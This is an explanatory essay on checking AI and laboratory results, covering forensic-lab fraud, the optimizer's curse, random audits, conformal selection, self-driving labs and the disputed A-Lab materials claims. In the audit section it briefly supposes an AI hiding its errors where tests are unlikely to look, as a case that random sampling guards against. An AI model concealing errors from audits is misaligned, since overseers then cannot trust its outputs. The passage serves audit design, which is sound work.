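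The backlog probably helped Dookhan keep her job. The employees who went to the state police said that health officials had ignored warnings about her because they were so pleased with her productivity. The laboratory also received about $215,000 over three years from a federal grant, which it used to reduce the backlog. The grant required it to report serious misconduct, and the inspector general suggests that fear of losing the money may have contributed to the managers' silence about tests that had never been done.

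The smear laboratories fit the incentive argument better, because they paid staff to hurry and patients suffered most of the harm. A rushed reading still provides some information, unlike an invented result, because a technician who spends two minutes on a slide catches some lesions. The Gray Sheet's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* reports that of the first two laboratories penalized under the law, one had made up patients' results and the other had deficiencies in its smear testing.

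A limit on output can help with both. If Hinton had investigated every chemist who reported more than 350 samples a month, it would have had reason to examine Dookhan's work in her first full year. But a limit would not catch someone who made up results at an ordinary pace.

Hinton's other chemists also took shortcuts but did not invent results. When the police sent in a hundred bags of suspected heroin, a chemist might test and weigh ten and estimate the rest. The inspector general considers this acceptable if the chemist selects the bags at random and reports how uncertain the estimate is. Hinton's chemists often did neither, although they disclosed how many bags they had tested.

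### Laboratories that let the queue grow

Except in Dookhan's work, the Hinton laboratory reduced its testing without misleading anyone about which samples it had tested. After the 2009 ruling, it stopped analysing drugs from undercover purchases, asked prosecutors which cases had already ended, and sent some samples to other laboratories. Chemists could mark a sample "not tested" when a case no longer needed it.

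The remaining samples went into a backlog. An undated newspaper article reposted on Rave.ca says the backlog at Hinton and its sister laboratory in Amherst grew from about 1,500 samples to 6,200 in one year, and the average delay grew from two weeks to 71 days. In one month the laboratories received 3,372 samples and analysed 2,647.

The state police laboratory also let evidence wait. Its commander told CBS News that the delays came from chemists testifying in court and from the training needed for a new accreditation, an outside review of a laboratory's methods and staff. Hinton had put off accreditation for years, partly because its managers were too busy with the caseload. The police laboratory accepted longer delays to have its work checked, which was probably the better choice.

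Testing delays also harm people. State lawmakers found that evidence from sexual assaults could take weeks or months to process, and some people wait for toxicology results before deciding whether to go to the police. After the Hinton laboratory closed, the ABA Journal reported that some defendants' early court hearings were delayed for months while prosecutors waited for drug tests.

Organizations can also respond to a long queue by changing the test. According to The Dark Report, delays of six or seven months in reporting smear results led provincial health authorities in Canada to change how they screen for cervical cancer.

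### Why scandals cannot give a rate

These cases show that overloaded laboratories sometimes hurry or skip checks, but not how often. Journalists investigate laboratories that go wrong and rarely write about overloaded ones that test properly. Heavy workloads are also very common. Forensic Resources' *Crime Lab Backlogs and the Massachusetts Lab Scandal* cites a report in *Nature* that forensic laboratories across the United States were struggling to keep up. If nine in ten laboratories had a backlog, about nine in ten scandals would happen at those laboratories even if backlogs had no effect on cheating.

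The known cases were the easiest to detect. Dookhan's colleagues at Hinton became suspicious because she reported testing so many samples. A chemist there who invented 250 results a month would not have stood out.

Official penalties have the same weakness. Between 1992 and 1994, federal regulators closed 10 laboratories that read smears, less than 1% of the total. That count leaves out any dangerous laboratories that inspectors missed or punished more lightly. Inspectors' findings can also be disputed. When regulators cut off federal payments to a California laboratory after rereading 45 of its cases, the laboratory said that an independent reader had reached different results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*.

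The studies linking higher workloads to more missed smears are better evidence that overload weakens checks, because they do not depend on a scandal coming to light. But they measure the effect of hurrying, not of leaving slides unexamined. To estimate how often overload leads people to skip tests entirely, researchers would need to check the original test data at randomly chosen laboratories with and without long backlogs.

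## Testing only some of the proposals

A laboratory finds more correct proposals by testing the highest-scoring ones, but testing a random sample teaches it more about the proposals it leaves untested. It can also divide its tests between the two methods.

In the earlier example, 200 of the 500 best-scoring proposals (40%) were correct, but only about 11% of the other 5,250 were. The laboratory could not have detected this drop from its 500 results, because it had tested only the best-scoring proposals. If it had instead tested the top 450 and 50 picked at random from the rest, it would have found about 186 correct proposals instead of 200. But about six of the 50 random picks would have been correct, which would put the share among the untested proposals somewhere between 5% and 24%. That range is wide, but it clearly rules out 40%. Giving up 14 correct proposals to learn this is worthwhile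 only if somebody plans to use the untested ones.

Real searches show the same drop. *G protein-coupled receptors*, a review, describes a docking search of 138 million molecules for ones that bind the dopamine D4 receptor, a protein in the brain. The search had a hit rate of 24%, but the rate fell almost steadily as the docking score got worse. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) reports that the researchers tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores, which let them estimate that only about one molecule in 873 in the whole library would bind well, by a stricter standard than the one used for the 24%. Of the 81 new kinds of binding molecule, 30 also met the stricter standard, so it explains only a small part of the gap between the two rates.

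*Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz‑2* reports that 70% of 40 compounds chosen with Boltz-2, an AI model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins, blocked a human enzyme. The compounds came from a library of 50,240, and the model predicted that only 1.65% of the others would pass the same threshold. The 70% hit rate is good evidence about the compounds the model ranks highest, but almost no evidence about the roughly 98% it predicted would not pass.

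### The optimizer's curse

The best-scoring candidates usually turn out worse than their scores suggest, an effect Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each score reflects both the candidate's real quality and some error, so a laboratory that picks the highest scores favors candidates whose scores erred upward as well as good ones.

*Optimizer's curse* reproduces their illustration, in which a person compares three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

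The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, they reported an error in their simulation. If the true values are one unit apart, the person picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

A longer list makes the disappointment worse. Suppose that the candidates' true quality and the errors in their scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

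| Candidates on the list | Average score of the top candidate | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 100,000 | 6.20 | 3.10 |

The top candidate's true quality improves as the list grows, so the extra candidates are worth having. But half of its score is always error, and the score's overstatement of its quality rises from 1.09 to 3.10.

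Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It moves each score towards the average, and moves unreliable scores further. In the table, the laboratory should halve every score. This leaves the order unchanged, because all the scores are equally reliable, but it gives the laboratory realistic expectations.

If some scores are more reliable than others, the correction can also change which candidate the laboratory should test first. Suppose candidate A scores 3 with a typical error of 0.5, and candidate B scores 4 with a typical error of 1.5. After the correction, A's score is 2.4 and B's is only 1.2. The correction requires knowing how much candidates really vary and how large the errors are, and testing randomly picked candidates is a good way to find out. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions a paper its author co-wrote a year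 after Smith and Winkler's, which proposed a similar Bayesian remedy and had received three citations in about 20 years.

### False candidates at the top of huge libraries

Assuming that scoring errors follow a bell curve can make the optimizer's curse look milder than it is in practice. A scoring program may also make a few enormous errors, and on a long list, the proposals it overrates that badly can fill the top places.

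Lyu and colleagues used a docking program to screen 1.3 billion molecules against a protein, the sigma-2 receptor, and more than 98 of the top 100 were false candidates. The program had used the wrong form of these molecules, with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place, which made their fit look much too good. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

They illustrate the problem with an example. If the program wrongly rates one molecule in 100,000 as promising, a library of a million contains 10 false candidates and a library of a billion contains 10,000. Suppose these all rank at the top and the laboratory can test only 100 molecules. Ten of the molecules it tests will be false candidates if it uses the smaller library, and all 100 will be if it uses the larger one.

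Chemists can fix each flaw in the program once they know about it, but the resulting errors are too rare to show up in the trial runs that usually precede a large search. The errors also differ from one protein to the next. For the D4 receptor, the main errors involved molecules bent into unrealistic shapes.

A laboratory can avoid much of the damage without identifying the flaw. Lyu and colleagues suggest taking 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to the millionth place. In their simulations of very large libraries, this cut the share of false candidates from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It should sacrifice little quality, because the top million molecules in a library of a billion may have nearly the same score. Rescoring the top molecules with a different program can also help, as long as that program has different flaws.

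Large libraries are still worth searching. Mailhot and colleagues compared three searches for molecules that block the bacterial enzyme AmpC. The hit rate was 2% with 99 million molecules, 25% with 1.7 billion and 37% with 13.2 billion. The size of the first increase is uncertain, because the smallest search tested only 44 molecules, and *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) estimates that the increase was only about twofold. The evidence for the second increase is stronger. Among 187 molecules from each of the two larger searches, 27 from the largest library and 11 from the other were reasonably potent. The chemists filtered and inspected the high-scoring molecules before ordering any, so these results do not apply to a laboratory that simply buys the 100 with the highest scores.

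### What a random audit can show

A random audit tests proposals picked by chance, so that the results also say something about the ones nobody tested. Suppose a laboratory tests 300 of an AI's 100,000 answers at random and finds no failures. If 1% of the answers were wrong, each test would have a 99% chance of hitting a correct one, and the chance of 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is:

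highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

A failure rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 failures among the 100,000 answers. The audit can also easily miss rare faults. If 0.1% of the answers share a fault, the audit has only about a 26% chance of finding at least one of those answers.

| Random tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 answers | Chance of finding a fault present in 0.1% of answers |
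|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 | almost 100% |

These figures assume that the test never misses a failure. If it misses one in five, 300 clean tests count as only 240, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to 1.25%. An audit that finds a few failures can still be useful. Three failures in 300 tests would mean that the true failure rate is probably below 2.6%, which may be good enough.

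By the same arithmetic, a few failed tests are weak grounds for giving up on a method. In *CACHE Challenge #1*, a team tested 24 compounds chosen with one search method and found no hits. Its other method had a hit rate of about 3.4%. The team calculated that if both methods were equally good, it would still have had about a 45% chance of finding no hits in 24 tests. It concluded that it could not say which method was better. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* gives a similar warning about one of its own searches, which tested only 34 molecules.

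*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 1,521 molecules from a single search. When the researchers drew smaller samples from those results, the hit rate became stable only once a sample contained several hundred molecules, whereas most searches test a few dozen.

### When one failure is too many

A guarantee of "below 1%" is enough when each failure costs little and does not make the others worse. If an AI picks 100,000 chemicals for a laboratory's first assay and each bad pick wastes $20, a 1% failure rate would waste $20,000. A much larger audit would probably cost more than that.

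The guarantee is nearly useless if a single wrong answer could kill somebody. A laboratory would have to test 95,000 of 100,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching one failure among them. It would do better to test every answer it intends to use, or to limit the harm any one answer can do. For instance, doctors can start a new drug at a very low dose in a few closely watched volunteers.

It helps to know which answers would be dangerous if wrong. If 1,000 of the 100,000 answers recommend doses for children, a random audit of 300 will include only about three of them. If the laboratory instead draws its whole sample of 300 at random from that group and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the group contains no more than eight failures. It will learn nothing about the other 99,000 answers, but that may not matter if mistakes there are harmless.

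An audit's result applies only to the list of proposals it sampled. If the developer updates the AI, or users start asking about a new subject, the old result is at best a rough guide. The proposals to test also have to be picked at random. If a technician skips the ones that are hard to make, the result covers only the easy ones. Random picks are useful even if the AI hides its errors where tests are unlikely, as long as it can't predict the picks.

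### Conformal selection

An audit gives a failure rate for the whole list. A laboratory may instead want to pick out a group of untested candidates and know roughly how many of them are wrong. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed a method for this called conformal selection. It works with any prediction model, although with a bad one it will pick few candidates or none.

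Their example shows why a model's stated confidence is not enough. They used a set of 41,127 compounds, about 3% of which were active against HIV. A standard method of making predictions with 90% confidence was right about 90% of the time overall, but about 80% of the compounds it labelled active were inactive. It labelled roughly nine in ten compounds "active or inactive", which can't be wrong, and the remaining tenth "active". Since only 3% of all compounds were active, most of the "active" labels had to be wrong. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of the compounds labelled active were inactive.

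Conformal selection controls the error among the chosen candidates directly. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a compound is active, it works like this:

1. Train a model on some of the tested compounds.
2. Set aside other tested compounds, which the model has not seen, as a calibration set. Use the model to score these and the untested candidates.
3. For each untested candidate, count the inactive calibration compounds that scored higher. Add one, then divide by the size of the calibration set plus one. The result is the candidate's p-value, and a small one means that few inactive compounds look this promising.
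4. For each possible cut-off, take the p-value of the lowest-scoring candidate above it, multiply by the total number of untested candidates, and divide by the number above the cut-off. This estimates the share of false candidates in the group.
5. Use the lowest cut-off for which this estimate stays within the target.

Suppose a laboratory has 999 calibration compounds and 1,000 untested candidates, and will accept a group in which 20% are false:

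| Cut-off score | Inactive calibration compounds above it | Untested candidates above it | Estimated share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 25 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 50 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 29 | 90 | 33% |

Of these cut-offs, the laboratory should use 0.7 and take the 50 candidates above it. The calibration set and the untested list are almost the same size, so if nine inactive compounds in the calibration set scored above the cut-off, about nine or ten in the untested list should too. Jin and Candès prove that the share of false candidates will not exceed the target on average, though it may be somewhat higher in any particular group.

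On the HIV compounds, the method kept its promise, but strict targets left most of the active compounds behind. The test list had about 8,000 compounds, and the results are averages over 100 random splits of the data:

| Target share of false candidates | Candidates chosen | Actual share that were false | Share of all active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 9.6% | 8% |
| 20% | 64 | 19.6% | 17% |
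| 50% | 240 | 49.5% | 41% |

A laboratory that plans to test every chosen candidate should probably accept the 50% target, because it would get about 120 active compounds from 240 tests. The 10% target makes more sense if the next step is expensive. Jin and Candès used a small neural network with very little training, so a better model would probably find more active compounds at each target.

The guarantee holds only if the tested and untested compounds are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. This is true if the laboratory picked the tested compounds at random from the same library as the untested ones. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) gives the same condition. In the HIV experiment, the condition held because Jin and Candès split the data at random.

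Many laboratories don't meet this condition. They test the most promising compounds first, so their calibration set contains better compounds than the untested list. An AI may also invent molecules unlike any the laboratory has tested, and then the number of inactive compounds that scored well in the past is a poor guide to the new ones. Jin and Candès acknowledge both problems and say that reliable selection in such cases may need more complicated methods, if it is possible at all.

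A random audit can supply the calibration set if it is large enough. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example has tested 500 proposals at random and wants a group from the other 5,250 with at most 20% false. The smallest possible p-value is 1 in 501, so by the formula the laboratory has to choose at least 53 proposals or none. With only 50 random tests, it would have to choose at least 559 or none. Fifty tests were enough to expose a false claim of 40%, but they would probably be too few for this.

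### Spending a limited number of tests

The methods so far treat each proposal separately. When several explanations compete, one experiment can bear on all of them, and the laboratory has to decide which experiment to run and when to stop. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, describe CARTOGRAPH, a program with rules for three decisions:

- **Select:** run the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty on points where the explanations still disagree.
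- **Resolve:** stop when the experiments have settled all of those points.
- **Refuse:** if even the best explanation fits the data badly, reject the whole set and withdraw any explanation already chosen.

The selection rule helps most in complicated problems. In a simulated system with eight unknown quantities, it picked the best next experiment in 65% of 144 trials, compared with 2% for choosing the experiment on which the explanations disagreed most. With two unknown quantities, the two rules tied in every trial.

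The refusal rule addresses the possibility that all the explanations may be wrong, which the other two rules cannot detect. Shah and Kartik simulated three drugs that the body processed in ways none of the program's explanations covered. In each case, the program chose an explanation in the first rounds and withdrew it later as the evidence against it grew. It kept its answer for a fourth drug, which one of the explanations correctly described. The rule depends heavily on its threshold for a bad fit. It rejected all three wrong answers at 0.25 but accepted them all at 0.35.

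They also tried the refusal rule on 40 successes reported by A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes new materials. A later manual analysis had found four of these inconclusive and confirmed the other 36. The rule flagged all four inconclusive claims and four of the confirmed ones. This would help a laboratory that can't test everything, because rechecking those eight claims would have uncovered the same problems as rechecking all 40. But four is a tiny sample, and a rule that catches only half of bad claims would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time.

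AI agents can also choose the measurements themselves. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 5 that searched a plate of small wells for the best reaction conditions and could measure only a limited number of wells. The researchers had already measured every well, so a simulator could return the real result for each one the agent chose. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, and it never reported a well as best without having measured it. The experiment used only one model and one plate, and the paper notes that simpler rules could also have exploited the plate's layout, so the agent may not be better than those rules.

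A lab can also stretch its budget by replacing some expensive measurements with cheap ones. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) propose an agent that predicts the result of an expensive test from a cheap one and orders the expensive test only when the prediction is uncertain. For example, a quick hardness test can predict how much pulling force a metal will withstand, at least within one family of alloys. If the hardness test costs $10 and the pulling test $200, testing 100 samples both ways costs $21,000. Testing all 100 for hardness but pulling only the 20 with the most uncertain predictions would cost $5,000.

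This saving depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own uncertainty. Hur and Lee warn that metal can break because of hidden pores, which a hardness test doesn't detect. An agent with no data on porous metal might make wrong predictions about it with high confidence. The laboratory could guard against this by also pulling a random ten of the other 80 samples, for another $2,000. So far the agent is only a proposal. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory and have not reported how well the agent works.

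Laboratories have reason to be careful with agents that plan experiments. Gupta, Hartford and Liu found in 2025 that some agents based on language models chose the same experiments even after the researchers had scrambled the earlier results, so the agents were evidently not learning from those results. Newer models may well do better, and a laboratory can easily check by repeating the scrambling test, which requires no physical experiments.

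A prediction model can also fail when a laboratory moves it to a new material or device. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) suggests deciding in advance how many measurements the model needs in the new setting and which to make first. After taking those measurements, the laboratory should decide whether to keep adjusting the model, leave it as it is, replace it with one built only from the new data, or do a full recalibration.

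To compare these methods, a laboratory needs to measure how much it learns for the money it spends. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing the information gained from an experiment by its cost, where information is the reduction in the uncertainty of the model's predictions. If a $200 test removes 10% of the uncertainty and a $20 test removes 4%, the $20 test gives four times as much information per dollar. An experiment that fails can score well if it rules out a large group of candidates. But an overconfident model will make useless experiments look informative, so the proposal requires laboratories to report how accurate the model's stated uncertainty is.

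Budget-sensitive discovery scoring instead measures what a system discovers with a limited number of tests. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that one such study, of a search for drug candidates, found that adding a language model to propose candidates brought no benefit beyond good selection.

Chen and colleagues tested whether stricter automatic filters lead to better discoveries. In 100 trials on each of two computer problems, factory scheduling and distributing computing work from vehicles, a language model proposed 20 solutions and filters of three strengths screened them. The strictest filter did not significantly improve the model's advantage over random proposals in the scheduling problem, and reduced it in the other. The model was tiny by current standards and neither problem involved physical tests, so the result may not carry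 over to a laboratory with a strong AI. The explanation is more general, though. A stricter filter helps only if it rejects the candidate that would otherwise have won, and in 199 of the 200 trials, the weak and standard filters led to the same winner.

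## Self-driving laboratories as checkers

Random audits and careful selection make the most of a fixed number of tests, while a self-driving laboratory increases that number. Its software chooses an experiment, machines run it and measure the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term for laboratories that carry out this full cycle, which excludes a screening robot that works through a fixed list of compounds.

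### One turn of the loop

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it works. Researchers give the laboratory a target, which is a compound that computer calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. The loop then runs as follows:

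1. A model trained on 33,343 published procedures looks for known materials similar to the target and suggests up to five sets of ingredients. Another model suggests a temperature.
2. A robot weighs and mixes the powders. Another robot loads them into a furnace, which holds them at the chosen temperature for four hours.
3. A third robot collects the cooled product once a machine has ground it, and puts it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan.
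4. Software works out from the X-ray pattern which compounds the powder contains and in what proportions.
5. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, the laboratory stops. Otherwise, a planning program chooses another recipe.

One target was a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. In the first four recipes, the ingredients probably melted at 1,100 °C, and the resulting glassy samples contained little of the target. At 800 °C, the same ingredients turned into two simpler phosphates, which had almost no chemical tendency to combine further. The planning program therefore selected ingredient combinations not yet known to form both phosphates. One of the new mixtures formed a different intermediate compound and, at 1,000 °C, produced a powder that was 75% target.

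The program also keeps a list of which pairs of compounds react and at what temperature. If a new recipe produces the same intermediates as an old one, the program does not test it at higher temperatures, because it can already predict the result. For some targets this removed up to 80% of the possible experiments.

### Optimizing and checking

A-Lab's loop searches for a better recipe. The same robots can also check a claim by looking for evidence that it is false, but this often requires different experiments.

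King describes two early robot scientists with different aims. Adam studied yeast genes, starting with several competing hypotheses and choosing the experiments that would best tell them apart. Eve looked for drugs, using each round of results to pick the next compounds to test. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve. Joress, DeCost and colleagues likewise observe that many self-driving experiments try to maximize some objective or find something new, and they propose a way to plan experiments around the knowledge to be gained instead.

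Suppose a company claims that its catalyst works at any temperature from 20 °C to 100 °C, and a laboratory can run 40 experiments. A program searching for the best temperature will soon find that the catalyst does well at about 70 °C and run most of the 40 experiments near there. If the catalyst fails below 35 °C, the program may never detect it. A program designed to check the claim would test the extremes early, even though it would predict worse results there.

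Stopping at the first success is also risky. A-Lab tested 353 recipes for 57 targets, or about six per target. Suppose a target is impossible to make, and the software wrongly reports success for one failed recipe in 20. Over six recipes, there is a 26% chance of at least one false success, and the loop stops when it gets one. Repeating the successful recipe and measuring the product by a different method would cut that chance to about 1%, if the second method had the same error rate and independent errors.

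An optimizing laboratory can also fail to make a material that was correctly predicted. A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, but Szymanski and colleagues blame the computer predictions for only three failures. Most of the others involved reactions that were too slow for the laboratory's standard procedure. When the researchers reground or reheated the samples from 11 failed targets, they reported two more successes.

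### Seven measures of performance

In 2024 Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani proposed seven measures that every published study of a self-driving laboratory should report. North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?* lists them. Some matter much more than others when the laboratory is checking a claim:

| Measure | What it describes | Importance for checking |
|---|---|---|
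| Degree of autonomy | How much guidance the system needs from people | Low, since a check that needs a person can be just as good |
| Operational lifetime | How long the system runs without intervention | Medium, since it affects how many checks fit into a year |
| Throughput | How long one experiment takes | Medium, for the same reason |
| Experimental precision | How well results agree when repeated | High, since random variation can hide a small failure |
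| Material usage | How much material each experiment uses | High if the sample is scarce, otherwise low |
| Accessible parameter space | How many of the relevant variables the system can cover | High, since the claim may fail only under conditions that the system cannot reach |
| Optimization efficiency | How much better the system chooses experiments than a baseline such as random choice | Low, unless the baseline comparison is about finding errors |

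None of the seven measures how often the laboratory's conclusions are right. Precision comes closest, but it only measures how well repeated results agree, so a laboratory whose software misread the same X-ray pattern the same way every time would score perfectly. Before relying on such a laboratory for checks, its owners should test it on samples of known composition. Some of these should closely resemble the target, because the software is most likely to misidentify those.

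### What counts as one experiment

The largest published figures for automated laboratories are hard to compare because each laboratory counts something different. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week in Salt Lake City. Its robots treat cells in plates of 1,536 wells and photograph them, and an AI system analyses the images. The figure probably counts each well as one experiment, which would mean about 1,430 plates a week. One well shows whether a treatment changed how some cells look, which can help researchers work out what a drug does but does not show that it helps patients.

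OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 reactions in a joint study in 2026. An OpenAI agent designed mixtures for making a protein without growing living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the agent used the results to design the next round. After several rounds, the cost of producing the protein was 40% below a published benchmark. Each experiment tested one mixture in search of a cheaper recipe, so the study was a large optimization that produced one main claim. Another laboratory could check that claim with far fewer reactions by making the best mixture and the benchmark several times each and comparing yields and costs.

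A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days. At that rate, it would need about 290 years to match one week at Recursion. But each of its experiments involved hours in a furnace and produced several grams of powder, enough to start testing the material in a device. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that success should be measured by how quickly a laboratory learns rather than by how many experiments it runs.

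### What A-Lab first reported

The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2023 under a slightly different title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets (71%) in 17 days. By comparison, a chemist may produce one or two materials in five years, according to Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026).

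The result mattered because Google DeepMind had just predicted up to 2.2 million new crystals, far more than chemists could make by hand. At a rate of 41 every 17 days, one A-Lab would need about 2,500 years to make them all, but several could have tested a useful sample.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious objections on X. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). In the resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

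### The objections

Most of the dispute is about how to read X-ray patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern that a suspected compound or mixture should give, then adjust the calculation until it best fits the measurement, a method called Rietveld refinement. A good fit does not prove that the compound is there, because different crystals can have almost identical patterns.

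Disorder makes this harder. In a crystal containing magnesium and nickel, the two metals may alternate in a regular arrangement or share the same positions at random. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered arrangements, because the standard calculations cannot represent a position that is part magnesium and part nickel. Real crystals are often disordered, so a program can predict a "new" ordered compound when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

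Leeman and colleagues examined 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed manual help. They left out of this count seven partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. They found four kinds of error:

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement too poorly to identify the compound | 18 |
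| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a different one, usually a disordered version that was already known | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database of crystal structures | 3 |

Of the 36 samples, 35 had at least one error, and many had more than one. The exception was the calcium iron phosphate described earlier, which A-Lab made only after it used its failed attempts to find a better route. But this compound was no longer new when the paper came out. Szymanski and colleagues note in their supplement that mineralogists described the compound as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, after the team first submitted its paper.

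Mg₃NiO₄ is one example of the mistake. The predicted ordered crystal should have produced an extra peak at about 21°, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing between the atoms also matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in the expected proportions, a material chemists have studied for many years. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made this mixture. They added that the ordered compound might still exist but would take a different method to make.

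Better software would not have fixed every case. Five of the compounds contained lead and antimony and were related to the pigment Naples yellow. In three of the five, antimony shares its positions with a metal that scatters X-rays in a very similar way, so an X-ray scan could hardly show whether the two elements were arranged in an ordered pattern. To check the prediction, the laboratory needed a different kind of measurement.

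Leeman and colleagues say the A-Lab analysis looked for evidence that the target was present without properly ruling out known materials. They recommend first trying to explain the pattern with every known compound the ingredients could plausibly form, as well as leftover ingredients and contaminants. They say a chemist should claim a new material only if these explanations fail.

The program that carried out the refinements also had little training. According to the supplement, it learned from eight X-ray patterns, all of the same compound, and the team then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. A-Lab's targets contained 33 different elements.

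### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* says he provided new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. This does not settle the dispute, because a known disordered compound contains the same elements as its ordered version. Ceder also accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That aim was reasonable, but the paper had also claimed to have made new materials, and that claim depended on correct analysis.

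In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%, and the original paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". The summary line on a copy in the PubMed Central archive still says A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds.

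The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, and the correction does not show that any of them was new. Under the correction, a sample is a success if it contains the target in an ordered or partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues would call many of those disordered samples known materials, so the two sides disagree partly about what A-Lab was supposed to prove.

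They also disagree about the quality of some fits, and neither analysis is ideal. The A-Lab team was checking its own work. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which gave them lower-quality data, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. Neither reanalysis included new measurements of the disputed powders. There is good evidence that A-Lab can quickly make many of the chemical compositions it aims for, but little evidence that it discovered new materials.

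Interpretation was the weak part of this work. A-Lab ran its synthesis experiments in 17 days, and at eight minutes a scan, 353 X-ray measurements would take less than two days. Agreeing on a corrected interpretation of the X-ray patterns took more than two years, although the journal's procedures took up some of that time.

The team has since changed its method, and Dairaghi reports that its newer X-ray software flags ambiguous results for a human expert. But the problem extends beyond A-Lab. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs materials, had generated a supposedly new compound that was already in its training data. He links this error to the same confusion between ordered compounds and known disordered ones.

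### What robots still cannot check

A self-driving laboratory can check only the proposals that suit its equipment. The A-Lab team began with 432 candidates that appeared to be new to the laboratory. Only 146 were stable in air, which A-Lab requires because it handles powders in the open. From these, the team chose 57 with readily available ingredients. A-Lab attempted 13% of the original candidates, and its success rate may not apply to the rest.

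Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the path to autonomy*, describe how much work it took to automate chemistry that air would spoil. Their team at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, wanted to find liquids in which the charged molecules of a flow battery would last longest. The most trusted method measured one sample at a time, and studying just 15 combinations had once taken four months. The researchers then tried three other methods:

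- Nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses a magnetic field to identify molecules, was faster. But the results were too ambiguous for software to interpret without a lot of help, and following more than ten samples at once was difficult.
- Gas chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components, gave clearer results. However, each time the needle took a sample, it left a hole in the seal that let air in, so the team had to prepare many extra samples.
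- A plate reader, which measures how the colour of many small samples changes, worked once the team had put it in a sealed box filled with nitrogen. With two readers, the laboratory could test 768 samples a week.

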